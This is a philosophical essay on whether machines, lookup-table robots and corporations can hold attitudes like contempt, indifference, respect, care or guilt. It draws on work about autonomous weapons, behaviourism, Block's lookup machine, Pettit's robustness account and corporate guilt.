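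Their other argument would apply even to a machine that always made the right choice. *Should we stop killer robots* compares a human soldier with sound moral judgement, who picks the wrong target 20% of the time because he is slow and misreads the scene, with a machine that does so only 5% of the time. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser accept that machines could become better than people at finding the right targets. But they think that anyone who makes life-and-death decisions should act for the right reasons, and a machine that spared a civilian would not do so because killing her was wrong.

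They compare the machine with a sociopathic soldier who behaves correctly but isn't moved by moral reasons. We would be uneasy about sending him to fight, and more uneasy about a policy of recruiting large numbers of people like him. They don't think this rules out autonomous weapons absolutely, because the weapons could be so much better than human soldiers in other ways that this would outweigh the objection.

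The claim that a machine can't act for reasons can rest on either of two accounts. On one, acting for a reason takes a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. On the other, it takes treating some consideration as counting in favour of the act. Two of the three philosophers return to the question in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, by Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, and add that the necessary mental states probably require consciousness. They also concede that the objection "cuts both ways", because a machine that can't act for the right reasons can't act for the wrong ones either. If most soldiers killed from evil motives, we would therefore have a reason to welcome the machines. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, goes further and rejects the original argument as unsound.

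The concession partly supports the strong view, since a loan program that can't refuse Ann for a bad reason can't refuse her out of contempt. But the comparison with the sociopath makes it harder to deny that the program is indifferent to her. A sociopathic soldier is a very clear case of indifference, and he is indifferent because other people's suffering gives him no reason to hold back. If a machine is objectionable in the same way, it seems to be indifferent in the same way.

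Purves, Jenkins and Strawser could answer that the sociopath, unlike the machine, acts for some reasons, such as wanting a promotion. That answer would work only if the machine had no desires, and Altehenger and colleagues hold that Tesber does have some. The disagreement would then be about whether a desire has to be conscious, which the example of the soldier doesn't help settle.

In *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*, Kenneth Himma connects machines' shortcomings with agency itself, describing agents as intentional beings that perform acts. A dog is an agent, but a tree isn't, because growing leaves isn't something the tree does by acting. People are also rational agents because, unlike dogs, they can deliberate about reasons.

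Moral agents must also choose their acts freely and know right from wrong. Knowing right from wrong requires understanding concepts such as "wrong" and basic moral principles, recognizing the facts that make a principle relevant, and being able to apply it in clear cases. Himma thinks that these capacities presuppose consciousness, and that it makes no sense to praise or punish something that can't feel pride or shame.

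This may show that the loan program isn't accountable to Ann, but not that it has no attitude toward her. Infants and dogs aren't accountable either, yet they can have attitudes toward people. A dog can hate a postman even though it can't deliberate about whether he deserves it.

Himma's distinction between a dog and a tree is more relevant to attitudes. If the program is like the tree, its refusing Ann is like a branch falling on her, and the question of contempt doesn't arise. But the program changes what it does in response to the information that Beth isn't from the district, which a falling branch can't do. To classify the program with the tree despite this difference, we would need to know what makes something an intentional being, and Searle and his critics disagree about that. *Do others mind?* rejects the requirement of internal mental states, even for moral agents.

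### Respect as answering to another person

Suppose someone is standing on your foot. According to Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006), you are entitled to demand that he move, without having to tell him that the world would be better with less pain in it or remind him that he is fond of you. If he respects you, he treats your demand as having authority over him. Darwall calls this authority second-personal because one person addresses the demand to another.

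Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, use this account to argue that people who treat chatbots as equals fail to respect themselves. They distinguish respect from obedience, since someone who thinks your demand is unjustified can refuse it respectfully, provided he takes it seriously and gives you his honest reasons. They also treat respect as both an attitude and a way of acting, so a fake apology doesn't count as respect.

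A demand also implies some respect for the person who receives it, because it makes sense only if he can understand that you are entitled to make it. From this, their argument about chatbots runs roughly as follows:

1. If you treat someone's claims as authoritative, you give that person a kind of authority over you.
2. Between equals this is no humiliation, because each has the same authority over the other.
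3. A chatbot can't recognise anyone's authority, because it can't respond to moral reasons or form the necessary attitudes.
4. So if you treat a chatbot as an equal, you give it authority over you and get none in return, which is a kind of submission.

They illustrate this with the Roman emperor Caligula, who according to legend wanted to make his horse Incitatus a consul. In their telling, he also wanted to make the senators heed the horse's opinions. A horse in the senate may be funny, but having to treat it as an equal is humiliating, because the horse can't treat the senators as equals in return. Similarly, there is no harm in thanking a toaster as a joke, but it would be different if someone insisted that you thank it as if you meant it.

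Van der Rijt and colleagues object to chatbots that handle complaints, but not to a helpdesk chatbot that sends you a link for rebooking a flight. Suppose the loan program started reading Ann's complaints, refunded her fees and told her it was very sorry. She would have her money, but by complaining she also asked someone to acknowledge sincerely that a wrong was done. On their view, a chatbot can never do that. A helpdesk worker who mechanically recites company policy doesn't do it either, but he could, and helpdesk workers sometimes do.

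An agent therefore needs only the capacity for second-personal recognition, not its constant use, so detached adults meet the requirement but infants and dogs don't. If a baby lets go of your hair, it won't be because you are entitled to make her, but she can still trust her father. If so, second-personal recognition is necessary for respect but not for every attitude. This doesn't count against van der Rijt and colleagues, whose argument requires only that chatbots can't give respect.

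That claim relies on what they call the dominant view, that current language models have no beliefs, desires or emotions. The view is less secure for beliefs, because there is evidence that crediting capable models with beliefs predicts their behaviour. But believing things about Ann is not the same as recognising her authority. Something closer to recognition may turn out to be useful. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots that have to tell combatants from civilians should also be able to interpret blame and respond to it properly.

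A chatbot might reconsider whenever a customer objects, give its reasons when it refuses, and change its conduct when she shows that it has wronged her. It would then do most of what Darwall describes. Van der Rijt and colleagues would call this mimicry, because the attitude behind it isn't sincere. With people, we test sincerity partly by seeing whether they keep their promises when doing so is against their interests and nobody is checking. A chatbot could pass that test too, and van der Rijt and colleagues would then need to explain what sincerity requires beyond a disposition to act this way.

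*Why machines cannot be moral* draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to suggest one possible answer: the force of an ethical claim depends partly on the life history of the person who makes it, so a machine could offer only a "shallow simulacrum of ethics". It seems to matter whether the person who tells Ann "I know how hard this is" has ever been poor. But relevant experience is more plausible as a requirement for moral authority than for respect. A young man who has had an easy life can take Ann's complaint seriously without being in a position to advise her.

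### Whether the robot does the killing

Respect for a person also matters when there is no conversation. In *Robots and respect* (2016), Robert Sparrow asks what would be wrong with an autonomous weapon that reliably attacked only legitimate targets. He starts from Thomas Nagel's view that even in war, what we do to another person must express "an attitude to him rather than just to the situation". Soldiers can meet this requirement even when they kill an enemy, but only if they maintain an interpersonal relationship with him. For instance, when they ask whether he is a civilian, they acknowledge that he may have a right not to be attacked.

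An autonomous weapon seems to remove this relationship. It can sort people into combatants and civilians, but it isn't a moral agent and can't acknowledge anyone's rights. Sparrow writes that in some fundamental sense nobody decides whether the target should live or die, and that this appears profoundly disrespectful.

He admits that this argument, the strongest version of his case, works only if the robot itself does the killing. We could equally regard the robot as a tool and the officer who launches it as the killer. The officer wouldn't know exactly whom the robot would kill, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 km away usually doesn't know that either, and a landmine kills whoever steps on it. If the people who use these weapons can have the right kind of relationship with those they kill, it is hard to see why the officer who launches the robot couldn't.

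The argument therefore works only if the robot has enough agency to count as the killer but not enough to have a relationship with its victim. Skerker and colleagues point out that a robot that was a full moral agent could acknowledge the features of its targets that make them liable to attack. Sparrow suggests that an "artificial agent" might be able to interrupt the officer's intention without being a moral agent. He also thinks that some of the weapons being designed have no agency at all.

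An agent of this intermediate kind would be a difficult case for the strong view. If it has enough agency to kill a man, and gives no weight to whether he lives, we may wonder why it can't be indifferent to him. Sparrow can reply that indifference, like respect, is possible only in relationships between persons, but his argument about killing assumes this claim, and the strong view has to establish it.

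If the robot is only a tool, Sparrow relies on convention instead. Mutilating a dead soldier causes him no suffering, but it is a war crime because it expresses disrespect. What counts as mutilation depends partly on what people in a society think. A survey found high levels of public hostility to letting robots kill people, and Sparrow infers that most people regard this as treating human beings like vermin. Sending such a weapon would then express disrespect, whatever the officer who sent it felt.

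Skerker and colleagues doubt that a survey is enough to support the argument from convention. They also object that the other weapons people regard as evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to their victims, whereas an autonomous weapon could fire the same missile as a human pilot. Conventions also change, and if people became used to robot weapons and stopped seeing them as insulting, the argument would no longer hold, even though the machines would be no more capable of respect than before.

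Skerker and colleagues propose a different basis for the objection. Soldiers give up their right not to be attacked, but only to agents who can reason morally and understand the value of human life. Skerker and colleagues think that machines can't understand this value because they have no personal projects and no sense of their own mortality. An officer can't transfer his permission to kill to something that can't bear the duties that go with it, so by deploying the machine he breaks the agreement between soldiers and disrespects the enemy.

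On this account, and on Sparrow's argument from convention, the disrespect comes from the officer. In the loan office case, the same reasoning might show that the lender disrespected Ann by leaving her to a program, but it wouldn't settle whether the program had any attitude toward her. We also couldn't require a sense of mortality or personal projects for attitudes in general, since a baby has neither.

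### Refusing recognition and being unable to give it

Contempt is harder to classify than respect. When the clerk ignores Ann's complaint, he refuses to treat her as someone he has to answer to. People can refuse only what they could have given, so a man who walks on when you shout is ignoring you if he hears you, but not if he is deaf. If contempt is a refusal of this sort, the loan program can't despise Ann unless it can recognise her claims. On this view, a dog couldn't despise her either. That seems acceptable, because a dog that growls at Ann is hostile to her or afraid of her, and we would call it contemptuous only as a joke.

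But people also use "contempt" for a settled habit of treating someone as if she didn't count. A man brought up to believe that servants have no claims on anyone may never refuse a servant recognition, because it never occurs to him that she could ask for it, yet he still despises her. A defender of the strong view can reply that he has the capacity for recognition, since he would take a duke's complaint seriously, but fails to use it with the servant. The program, as described, has no capacity to recognize anyone.

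Indifference seems possible without recognising the other person's claims. A dog that sleeps on while a stranger falls downstairs may be indifferent to him, even though it can't recognise his claim to be helped. If so, the program's inability to recognise Ann's claims doesn't prevent it from being indifferent to her. A defender of the strong view would have to show instead that nothing in the program is about her, that it never acts for reasons, or that indifference requires a capacity to feel.

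## What separates an attitude from mere behaviour

An attitude seems to be more than a disposition to treat people in certain ways. A landmine can remain disposed to kill whoever steps on it decades after a war ends, and a bridge too low for buses keeps out people who travel by bus, but nobody believes that the mine hates walkers or that the bridge despises the poor.

The weak view is meant to avoid this by requiring that treating someone involve acting, at least in the thin sense of selecting one course of action over others in pursuit of a goal. But engineers can build a mine that ignores footsteps and explodes only under a tank. If that mine isn't selecting its targets, we need to know why a program that sorts loan applications counts as selecting among them.

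The words we use for behaviour can hide this difficulty. The philosopher Ned Block points out that the same movements could be a throw or a dance to get ants off, depending on their mental cause. "Insulting", "ignoring" and "attacking" also suggest something about what causes the movements. Described neutrally, the clerk makes Ann wait and then says no, and the mine goes off. A defender of the weak view has to find the difference between the two cases without using the loaded words.

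According to Winner's *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Long Island has about two hundred low overpasses, a few with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, and Robert Moses had them built that way to achieve a social effect. Joerges, in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, says the story isn't true, so we should treat it as a hypothetical case. Even if it were true, the contempt would be Moses's. An engineer who chose the same height to save concrete would have kept out the same buses without despising anyone. The bridge also responds only to the height of vehicles. It would stop a coach full of wealthy passengers and let through a poor family in a borrowed car, so its disposition isn't toward the poor, even though they are usually the ones it keeps out.

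### Contempt that never shows

The weak view may also leave out too much. A man could despise Ann all his life and always be courteous to her. Putnam (1965), in *Brains and Behavior*, imagined whole communities that hide their pain in a similar way. He was arguing against logical behaviourism, which originally held that we can translate all talk about the mind into talk about actual and possible behaviour.

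Putnam's "super-spartans" have trained themselves to suppress every involuntary sign of pain, such as wincing, screaming or sweating. If they mention being in agony, they do so in a pleasant voice. They feel pain and dislike it as much as we do, but they think it important not to show it. His "super-super-spartans" won't even admit to being in pain, and they pretend not to know the word. One of them might think that he will scream if this goes on for another minute, but that screaming would disgrace his family. If the story makes sense, being in pain doesn't guarantee any behaviour.

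Putnam compares pain with polio. When researchers discovered the virus that causes polio, doctors concluded that some patients with all the symptoms had never had the disease, because polio was what normally caused the symptoms, not the symptoms themselves. Similarly, he thinks pain is what normally causes wincing and groaning, so it can occur without them.

A behaviourist may object that nobody could check whether these people were in pain. Putnam replies that we could look for evidence in their brains. Suppose scientists found brain waves that a simple scheme could decode into a person's unspoken thoughts. If the same scheme decoded the super-super-spartans' waves into coherent English about unbearable pain, the best explanation would be that they were in pain and hiding it.

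We can't apply this directly to contempt, because someone can despise Ann while asleep or thinking about lunch. A defender of the weak view can also say that the courteous man is disposed to slight her, and that his manners mask the disposition as packing masks a glass's fragility. But suppose he thinks how worthless she is whenever he sees her, yet would be just as polite if he were drunk, unobserved or insulted by her first, because he thinks rudeness is shameful. The weak view seems to imply that he doesn't despise her, and I find that hard to accept.

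He might give up his principles at seventy, start sneering at Ann, and tell his friends that he had always thought this of her. A defender could say that he was disposed all along to sneer if he lost his principles. But almost anyone would sneer at Ann after some change of mind. We need a reason to say that this change revealed his contempt rather than created it, and the natural reason is that something was already there in him.

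A paralysed mother who loves her daughter is an easier case for the weak view. Repairing her nerves wouldn't change her mind, and she would then reach for her daughter's hand. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), distinguishes dispositions from capacities in a way that helps here. To describe a capacity, we have to add an internal state to the usual formula for a disposition. As a first approximation:

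If the system is in internal state s and input i occurs, it produces output o.

The mother has the capacity to comfort her daughter, and the internal state she lacks is a working nerve. The capacity isn't enough for love, since a nurse who dislikes the daughter could comfort her too. But the mother would comfort her daughter as soon as she could move, without any change in what she wants or believes. The courteous man would need different values.

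Block also discusses an older objection by Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. Someone who wants an ice cream will be disposed to take one he is offered only if he knows what it is and doesn't mind owing a favour. So we can't say what a desire will make someone do without mentioning his other mental states, and the same seems true of contempt. A man who thinks silence is the worst insult will stop talking to the people he despises, while another might stay silent to spare them.

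### A friend and a flatterer

Suppose Ann inherits a large sum of money. Carl and Dan both drive her to the hospital, listen to her worries and help her move house. Carl would do all this even if she had no money, but Dan does it only because he hopes she will leave him money in her will. They have behaved the same way so far, but Dan would stop if she lost the money.

Philip Pettit's *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015) explains why this difference matters. Pettit argues that love, friendship, honesty and respect each require someone to provide a simpler benefit robustly, meaning in a range of other circumstances as well as the actual ones. The lover provides care, the friend favour and the honest person truth. To respect someone is to leave her free to make her own choices, even when you would like to interfere. In an example Pettit borrows from Oscar Wilde, Gwendolen falls for a man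 she knows as Ernest. If she would drop him on learning that his name is Jack, we may doubt that she loves him.

Pettit requires Carl to benefit Ann only when something prompts it and there is no stronger reason against it. Carl needn't drive her to the hospital if she is well, or if his own child is having a medical emergency.

Robustness also differs from reliability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that Ann will lose her money before she next needs a lift. Dan's new car never breaks down, but Carl's old one fails one time in ten. Dan is then 99% likely to help her and Carl only 90% likely, although Carl is the friend. Hurley explains in a review of *The Robust Demands of the Good* that Pettit thinks we value these dispositions because they make us less vulnerable to what other people choose to do, and not just because they make harm less likely. If Ann lost her money, Dan would have a reason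 to abandon her, whereas Carl does not choose whether his car breaks down.

We can often identify a flatterer by imagining that he no longer gains anything by helping. We have to imagine a change in his expectations as well as in Ann's wealth, because if she lost her money but Dan expected her to win it back in court, he would go on helping. A man who helps her only because he thinks God will reward him for every kindness is harder to identify. Losing his faith would make him stop, but no change in Ann's circumstances would. The wider test can still distinguish him from Carl, but to apply it we have to ask which of his beliefs and desires keep him helping.

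Pettit's account has another difficulty. It doesn't require Carl to keep providing care after he loses the disposition to do so. Friendships can end without having been false. But critics can say that Dan also loses his disposition when the money goes, so abandoning Ann wouldn't count against him either. To exclude Dan, we need to say which ways of losing a disposition show that someone never cared, and that seems to depend on why he was helping.

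Hurley doubts that robust help is enough for friendship. He imagines a stranger who has been permanently conditioned, as in *A Clockwork Orange*, to do him favours even more reliably than his friends do. Hurley would value the favours, but he wouldn't think he had gained a friend. This is partly because friendship has to be mutual, whereas an attitude can be one-sided. It also matters what the conditioning did. If the stranger helps only because refusing would make him feel sick, he would stop helping if he took a pill for the nausea. If the conditioning made him want things to go well for Hurley, then perhaps he does care about Hurley, just as the brainwashed philosopher loves her work.

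### A machine that looks up the answer

No such test exposes the machine Block describes, because its programmers have planned for every test in advance. Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. A very large team of programmers stores those in which one party always replies sensibly, perhaps as Block's Aunt Bertha would. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person's next remark, it searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

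Block says this machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He compares it with Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. A larger table could cover a conversation longer than an hour, and if sense organs can register only finitely many different inputs in a given time, a table could also control a robot in every situation it might meet.

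The usual objections to behaviourism hadn't ruled out a behavioural definition of intelligence. A person can pretend to be in pain, but it seems that anyone who could pretend perfectly to be intelligent would have to be intelligent. Block's machine is meant to be a counterexample, since it would behave exactly as an intelligent person does without being intelligent.

Suppose programmers write a table that makes a robot behave as a loving friend of Ann's would. It fetches her water when she faints, keeps visiting after she loses her money, and tells her the truth when a lie would be easier. It passes every test that Carl passes. But the programmers may never have met Ann or formed any opinion of her. Jones's moves at least come from grandmasters who can play chess, whereas the affection the robot displays may be made up, like that of a character in a novel.

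*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that Block's machine is ruled out by its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. That is more plausible for a machine that only types than for a robot that brings Ann her water. Also, nobody could build the table. Even if Ann had only 1,000 possible remarks each time and spoke thirty times in an hour, the table would need to cover 1,000³⁰, or 10⁹⁰, different conversations, while the observable universe contains something like 10⁸⁰ atoms. So we needn't worry that a real machine works this way, but a definition of an attitude should still classify imaginary cases correctly.

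A defender of the weak view could accept that the robot cares about Ann. Block's conclusion is about intelligence, and if "attitude" just names a pattern of treatment, a system may not need intelligence to have one. This position is consistent but has a strange result. Suppose someone changed only the table entry for what the robot does if Ann faints on a Tuesday after talking about her sister, so that it steps over her. The robot would still help her in every other case. Changing how much Carl cares about Ann would affect what he does in many situations, but the table contains nothing we could change to make the robot care less in general.

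### Repairing the definition

A defender who wants to exclude the landmine and the bridge can require the system to represent the person. A mine responds to pressure, so a sack as heavy as the walker would also set it off, and the mine would not have misrepresented anything. The expanded loan program, by contrast, can misclassify Beth as someone from Ann's district and then correct the error. The representation must help determine how the system treats the person, but it doesn't have to be a full human concept of a person.

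The treatment should also vary with some facts about the person, and which facts they are helps to determine the attitude. A caring agent's treatment of her varies with what she needs, while an agent with contempt for her might give her word less weight than other people's, however honest she has been. Indifference can also meet this condition, even though an indifferent agent doesn't respond to how someone is doing. The loan program responds to whether Ann is likely to move her money elsewhere, but not to how long she has been waiting or how much she needs the loan.

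A single response isn't enough, so the pattern has to hold across many situations. Pettit's account is a better guide to which situations matter than a simple count is. To find out whether a program cares about Ann, we should look at cases where she still needs something but helping her is no longer convenient or profitable. We should look at these cases even if they are rare, because a thousand calls from contented customers would give us little evidence either way.

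Finally, the system must try other means to its end when one is blocked. If a regulator banned the bank from asking Ann's neighbours for extra papers, the expanded program might keep its costs down by making them wait longer. A mine, by contrast, has no other way to explode if its trigger is disconnected.

In *The AI-Stance* (2023), Strasser and Wilby defend a minimal kind of agency that depends on this ability. They reject the sharp division between intentional action and mere behaviour, under which everything a machine does counts as mere behaviour and every interaction with it counts as tool use. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought an intentional action requires a whole network of beliefs and desires. For example, someone can't intend to pour coffee unless she understands what pouring is and believes that coffee is a liquid. Strasser and Wilby reply that infants take part in joint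 activities without such an elaborate network, and that it is implausible that a child goes from having no intentions to having a complete network all at once.

They distinguish instrumental rationality, which is finding suitable means to a fixed end, from reflective rationality, which is choosing and reconsidering ends. In their view, some artificial systems have enough instrumental rationality to be partners in a social interaction, though not full moral agents. In 2023 they thought no machine could evaluate its own ends. That claim may soon be outdated, but the repaired definition doesn't depend on it. Like many employees, a system could treat Ann with indifference while pursuing a goal it never questions.

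Big Questions Online's *What Is the Role of Love in Human Freedom?* objects that missiles and computers have goals without caring about them, because caring requires emotions, as on Shoemaker's account. If that is right, a program cannot come to care about its goal just by getting better at choosing means to it. The objection is less damaging to the claim that a system can be indifferent to Ann, because it can fail to care about her whether or not it cares about its own goal.

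The table below applies the conditions to five systems. The lookup table is the one that controls Ann's robot friend, and the self-driving car is an ordinary one whose designers trained it to avoid hitting people.

| System | Represents the person? | Treatment varies with facts about the person? | Holds across many situations? | Adjusts means to ends? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Landmine | No, it registers pressure | Only with weight | No | No |
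| Thermostat | No, it registers temperature | Only if body heat warms the room | No | Barely, since it can only switch the heating on or off |
| Spam filter | Thinly, as the sender of a message | Yes, if it uses the sender's record | No, it only sorts mail | Hardly, though it may learn to sort better |
| Lookup table | Its behaviour suggests so, but it has only separate entries | Yes | Yes | Its behaviour suggests so, but it works nothing out |
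| Self-driving car | Yes, as a person on or near the road | Yes, such as where she is and how fast she is moving | Yes, but only in traffic | Yes, it can brake, steer or take another route |

A system that passes is a candidate for having some attitude, but passing doesn't show which one. The car gives weight to a pedestrian's safety if it would brake for her even when hitting her would have no consequences for its owner. But it might drive past her if she were bleeding on the pavement, so "care" would be too strong a word. A self-driving taxi such as Tesber, with the same skills but a different goal, could be indifferent to her.

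### Is the repaired view still weak?

The requirements that treatment vary with facts about the person and that the pattern hold across many situations leave the weak view as it was, because they only say what the dispositions must be like. The requirements that the agent represent the person and adjust means to ends can be read in two ways. If they only require the agent to behave like a system that represents Ann and pursues goals, the lookup table passes. If they require something inside the agent to stand for Ann and help it choose what to do, the table fails, but the definition is now about how the agent produces its behaviour, which is the functional view.

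A defender might instead keep the behavioural conditions and add only that the behaviour mustn't come from a stored script. Block points out that we can rule out one kind of inner process without requiring any particular alternative, so this condition wouldn't exclude creatures built quite unlike us, such as the BetaHydrians. But it would still make the attitude depend on more than how the system would treat people, and it doesn't address the case of the courteous man who hides his contempt.

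The defender also cannot say that the functional view adds something other than dispositions. Coates, in *Powerful Qualities, Phenomenal Properties, and AI* (2023), notes that the chess computer Deep Blue's disposition to make good moves depends on a complex structure of further dispositions inside the machine. A state that guides the loan program could likewise consist in how its parts are disposed to affect one another. But the weak view leaves out these internal dispositions, because it counts only the program's dispositions toward people.

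I think the repaired view is therefore a version of the functional view that requires very little inside the system. The weak view is still a good guide to evidence. No real machine could store the whole table, so if a machine treated Ann as a friend would in thousands of situations that nobody had planned for, it would probably contain something that kept track of her and her needs. When we can test only a few situations, we have more reason to look inside. For example, if the bank won't let anyone vary the conditions, the loan program's records may be the only way to tell whether the program is indifferent to Ann or relying on a faulty table.

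## Whether an attitude must be felt: companies, guilt and resentment

Suppose the bank opens the loan program's records and finds a state that represents people from Ann's district and makes the program give less weight to whatever they say. On the functional view, this could be contempt. But if the program isn't sentient, being in that state doesn't feel like anything, and some people will say for that reason alone that it can't be contempt.

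The claim that attitudes require sentience has a stronger and a weaker version. On the stronger version, an agent must be disposed to have certain feelings. A man who resents his brother might be disposed to feel angry when someone mentions him, for example. He doesn't have to feel this all the time, since he still resents his brother while asleep. Schwitzgebel counts such dispositions as part of the pattern that makes up an attitude but doesn't require any particular one. On the weaker version, the agent need only be able to feel something, even if the attitude itself involves no feeling. An employer could then be indifferent to his staff without feeling anything about them, but a program that feels nothing couldn't be indifferent to anyone.

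### Why guilt and love seem to need feeling

Suppose Ann's brother Tom missed their mother's funeral because he couldn't be bothered to go. He has since apologised, paid for the headstone and turned up to every family event. But he has never felt bad about it, and he thinks of the funeral much as he thinks of an invoice he paid late. Ann would probably say that Tom knows he was wrong, but not that he feels guilt.

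Caring seems similar. In *Caring, Identification, and Agency*, Shoemaker (2003) offers a theory of self-determination in which caring is a disposition to have certain emotions. A father who cares about his daughter will be glad when she does well and upset when she doesn't. If he pays all her bills but isn't distressed to hear that she is dying, we may doubt that he cares about her. On this account, an agent without emotions can't care about Ann.

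Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, rejects what he calls the naïve argument that machines can't have emotions because they can't feel, though he doesn't claim to have shown decisively that machines can have emotions. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio distinguishes emotions such as fear, which he regards as bodily and cognitive reactions, from the feelings in which we experience those reactions. A driver may brake hard, with her heart racing, before she notices that she is afraid. On William James's older view, the emotion is the experience of the bodily state, so she isn't afraid until she feels that state. Damasio's distinction supports attributing emotions to the loan program less than it might seem to, because the program has no bodily reactions either.

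Something can also play part of guilt's role without being guilt. Teesside University's *Can AI 'feel' guilt?* (2025) describes research in which guilt was a stable strategy for simple software agents, benefited them and increased cooperation. This suggests that guilt can be useful to agents that feel nothing, but only if we already call the strategy "guilt".

Our reaction to Tom is hard to interpret because feelings and conduct usually go together in people. If Tom feels nothing about the funeral, we suspect he would skip another one if he could get away with it. We may be objecting to that suspected disposition rather than to the missing feeling. An agent that reliably behaves as guilty people do but cannot feel would help us tell which it is. Some philosophers think companies are such agents.

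### How a group can hold a view that its members reject

A group agent is an organisation, such as a company, that we treat as having aims and acting on them in its own right. We say, for example, that a bank wants to expand or believes that interest rates will fall. Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that we can't always mean just that its directors do, because a group can hold a view that most of its members reject.

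A court with three judges shows how. Ann sues the bank, and the law says that it owes her compensation if and only if it promised to read every complaint and left hers unread. The judges vote as follows:

| | Did the bank promise to read every complaint? | Did it leave Ann's unread? | Does it owe her compensation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
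| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but a court that adopted the majority's three answers would contradict itself. It would hold that the bank met both conditions for owing Ann compensation and that it owed her nothing.

The court could let the judges vote on everything and accept the contradiction. Or it could let them vote only on the first two questions, the premises, and work out the conclusion from the results. It would then rule for Ann, although only one judge thinks she should win. With more premises, a court can reach a verdict that none of its judges accepts. Suppose that, to win, Ann must also have lost money because of the bank's silence, and that each judge rejects a different one of the three premises. Every premise passes by two votes to one, so Ann wins, although all three judges think she should lose.

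The court's verdict depends on what the judges think about each premise, not on how many of them think Ann should be compensated. Suppose Judge 3 changed her mind and agreed with Judge 2 about both premises. There would still be one judge for Ann and two against, but a majority would now think that someone had read the complaint, so the court would rule against Ann.

Pettit thinks most organisations come under heavy pressure to reason from premises in this way. Shoemaker (2019), in *Blameworthy but Unblamable*, explains that an organisation's earlier decisions serve as premises for later ones, and that nobody could rely on it if it kept contradicting itself. In June, a bank's loan committee might have to refuse an application that every member would like to approve, because the refusal follows from policies the committee adopted in January.

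Not everyone accepts this picture of groups. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts it with an account of how individuals align their intentions with one another, based on Michael Tomasello's research in developmental psychology. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, defends the further claim that some organised groups bear a responsibility that doesn't reduce to that of their members.

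The voting example is of limited use in deciding whether an attitude must be felt. It shows that a group can hold a view that none of its members holds. But a verdict is a propositional attitude, and a court can decide that Ann is owed money without respecting her, despising her or feeling sorry for her.

### Guilt at a chemical company

Björnsson and Hess (2017), in *Corporate Crocodile Tears?*, extend the idea from beliefs to guilt and indignation. They imagine Acme, a company that makes industrial chemicals and is committed to making a profit and, less firmly, to protecting the environment. A competitor, B-Corp, publicly accuses Acme of polluting a river. A quick investigation suggests the accusation may be true, and the board votes unanimously to adopt the position that Acme is responsible.

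Acme then reprimands the managers who designed the production line and hires a consultant to find out what went wrong. It gives money to environmental causes and begins the long, expensive work of preparing to clean up the river. All this could happen even if every employee privately thought the accusation was false. They would be carrying out Acme's policy, as they do when they make a product they would never buy.

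Björnsson and Hess compare Acme's reaction with the features we associate with guilt. A guilty person believes she is to blame for something because she showed ill will or too little regard. She keeps her attention on it, regrets it, accepts criticism, compensates the people she harmed and tries to change. She does at least some of this for its own sake. Without that last feature, Acme's apology would be insincere, the "crocodile tears" of the paper's title.

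They think Acme can have that feature too. Its policy may be to apologise and pay whenever it has caused harm, even at a loss. The directors may have written the policy because they were worried about Acme's image, but human guilt may also have evolved because it helped our ancestors stay on good terms with their neighbours, and we don't conclude that everyone who feels guilty is scheming.

Next in the story, a thorough investigation finds that B-Corp caused the pollution and accused Acme to escape the blame. Acme takes back its apologies and publishes the evidence. Its departments consider ways to retaliate, and their proposals grow harsher as B-Corp goes on denying everything. Björnsson and Hess treat this as Acme's equivalent of indignation. Indignation should respond to whether the other party admits its fault, and Acme's response does so, while a mere show of anger would not.

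They answer the objection that Acme feels nothing by asking what the feeling of guilt does for a person. It motivates her to make amends without calculating what she will gain, and it keeps her attention on what she did even when she has other concerns. Acme can achieve both through policies, promotions and penalties, so they think it doesn't need the feeling.

A critic can reply that guilt is supposed to hurt. If we are indignant with someone, we aren't satisfied when he calmly admits his fault and mends his ways. Björnsson and Hess answer that an organisation that tries to change its values will come into conflict with its own habits. Because the organisation is motivated to avoid such conflict, they argue, the conflict can satisfy indignation as well as pain can. This is the least convincing part of their case. People who want a wrongdoer to suffer want things to go badly for him, and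 it is unclear that things go badly for Acme itself, rather than for its staff and shareholders, when it has to reorganise a department.

They argue only that if a company can have the equivalents of beliefs and desires, it can also have "moral equivalents" of guilt and indignation, meaning states that fill whatever role moral agency requires of those emotions. They don't conclude that companies feel guilty, or even that companies have guilt, and they leave open whether these states are strictly emotions. Someone who thinks guilt must be felt could accept every detail of the story and say that Acme has guilt*, like Schwitzgebel's "belief*".

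Caring may be a better case for them. They suggest that what moral agency requires of a caring agent is:

- noticing the morally relevant features of a situation, including the presence of things to care about;
- responding to them directly and not for some further advantage;
- examining itself and changing its priorities when it finds that it has responded badly.

A bank that met these conditions toward Ann would notice that her rent was due, release her money without first working out whether this was profitable, and look for the cause if it found that it had been ignoring people like her. Shoemaker's theory implies that such a bank doesn't care about her if it has no emotions. But the comparison with the father who is calm about his dying daughter no longer gives this view much support. We doubted that the father cared partly because a person who feels nothing when his daughter is dying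 will probably neglect her in other ways, and we have stipulated that the bank won't neglect Ann.

### What an angry customer wants from BP

In April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which BP operated, killed eleven workers and started the largest marine oil spill in history. Shoemaker, who lived in New Orleans at the time, recalls that everyone was angry but nobody knew where to direct the anger. Some people boycotted BP-branded petrol stations, but BP had sold its stations years before, so the boycott hurt the small businesses that owned them.

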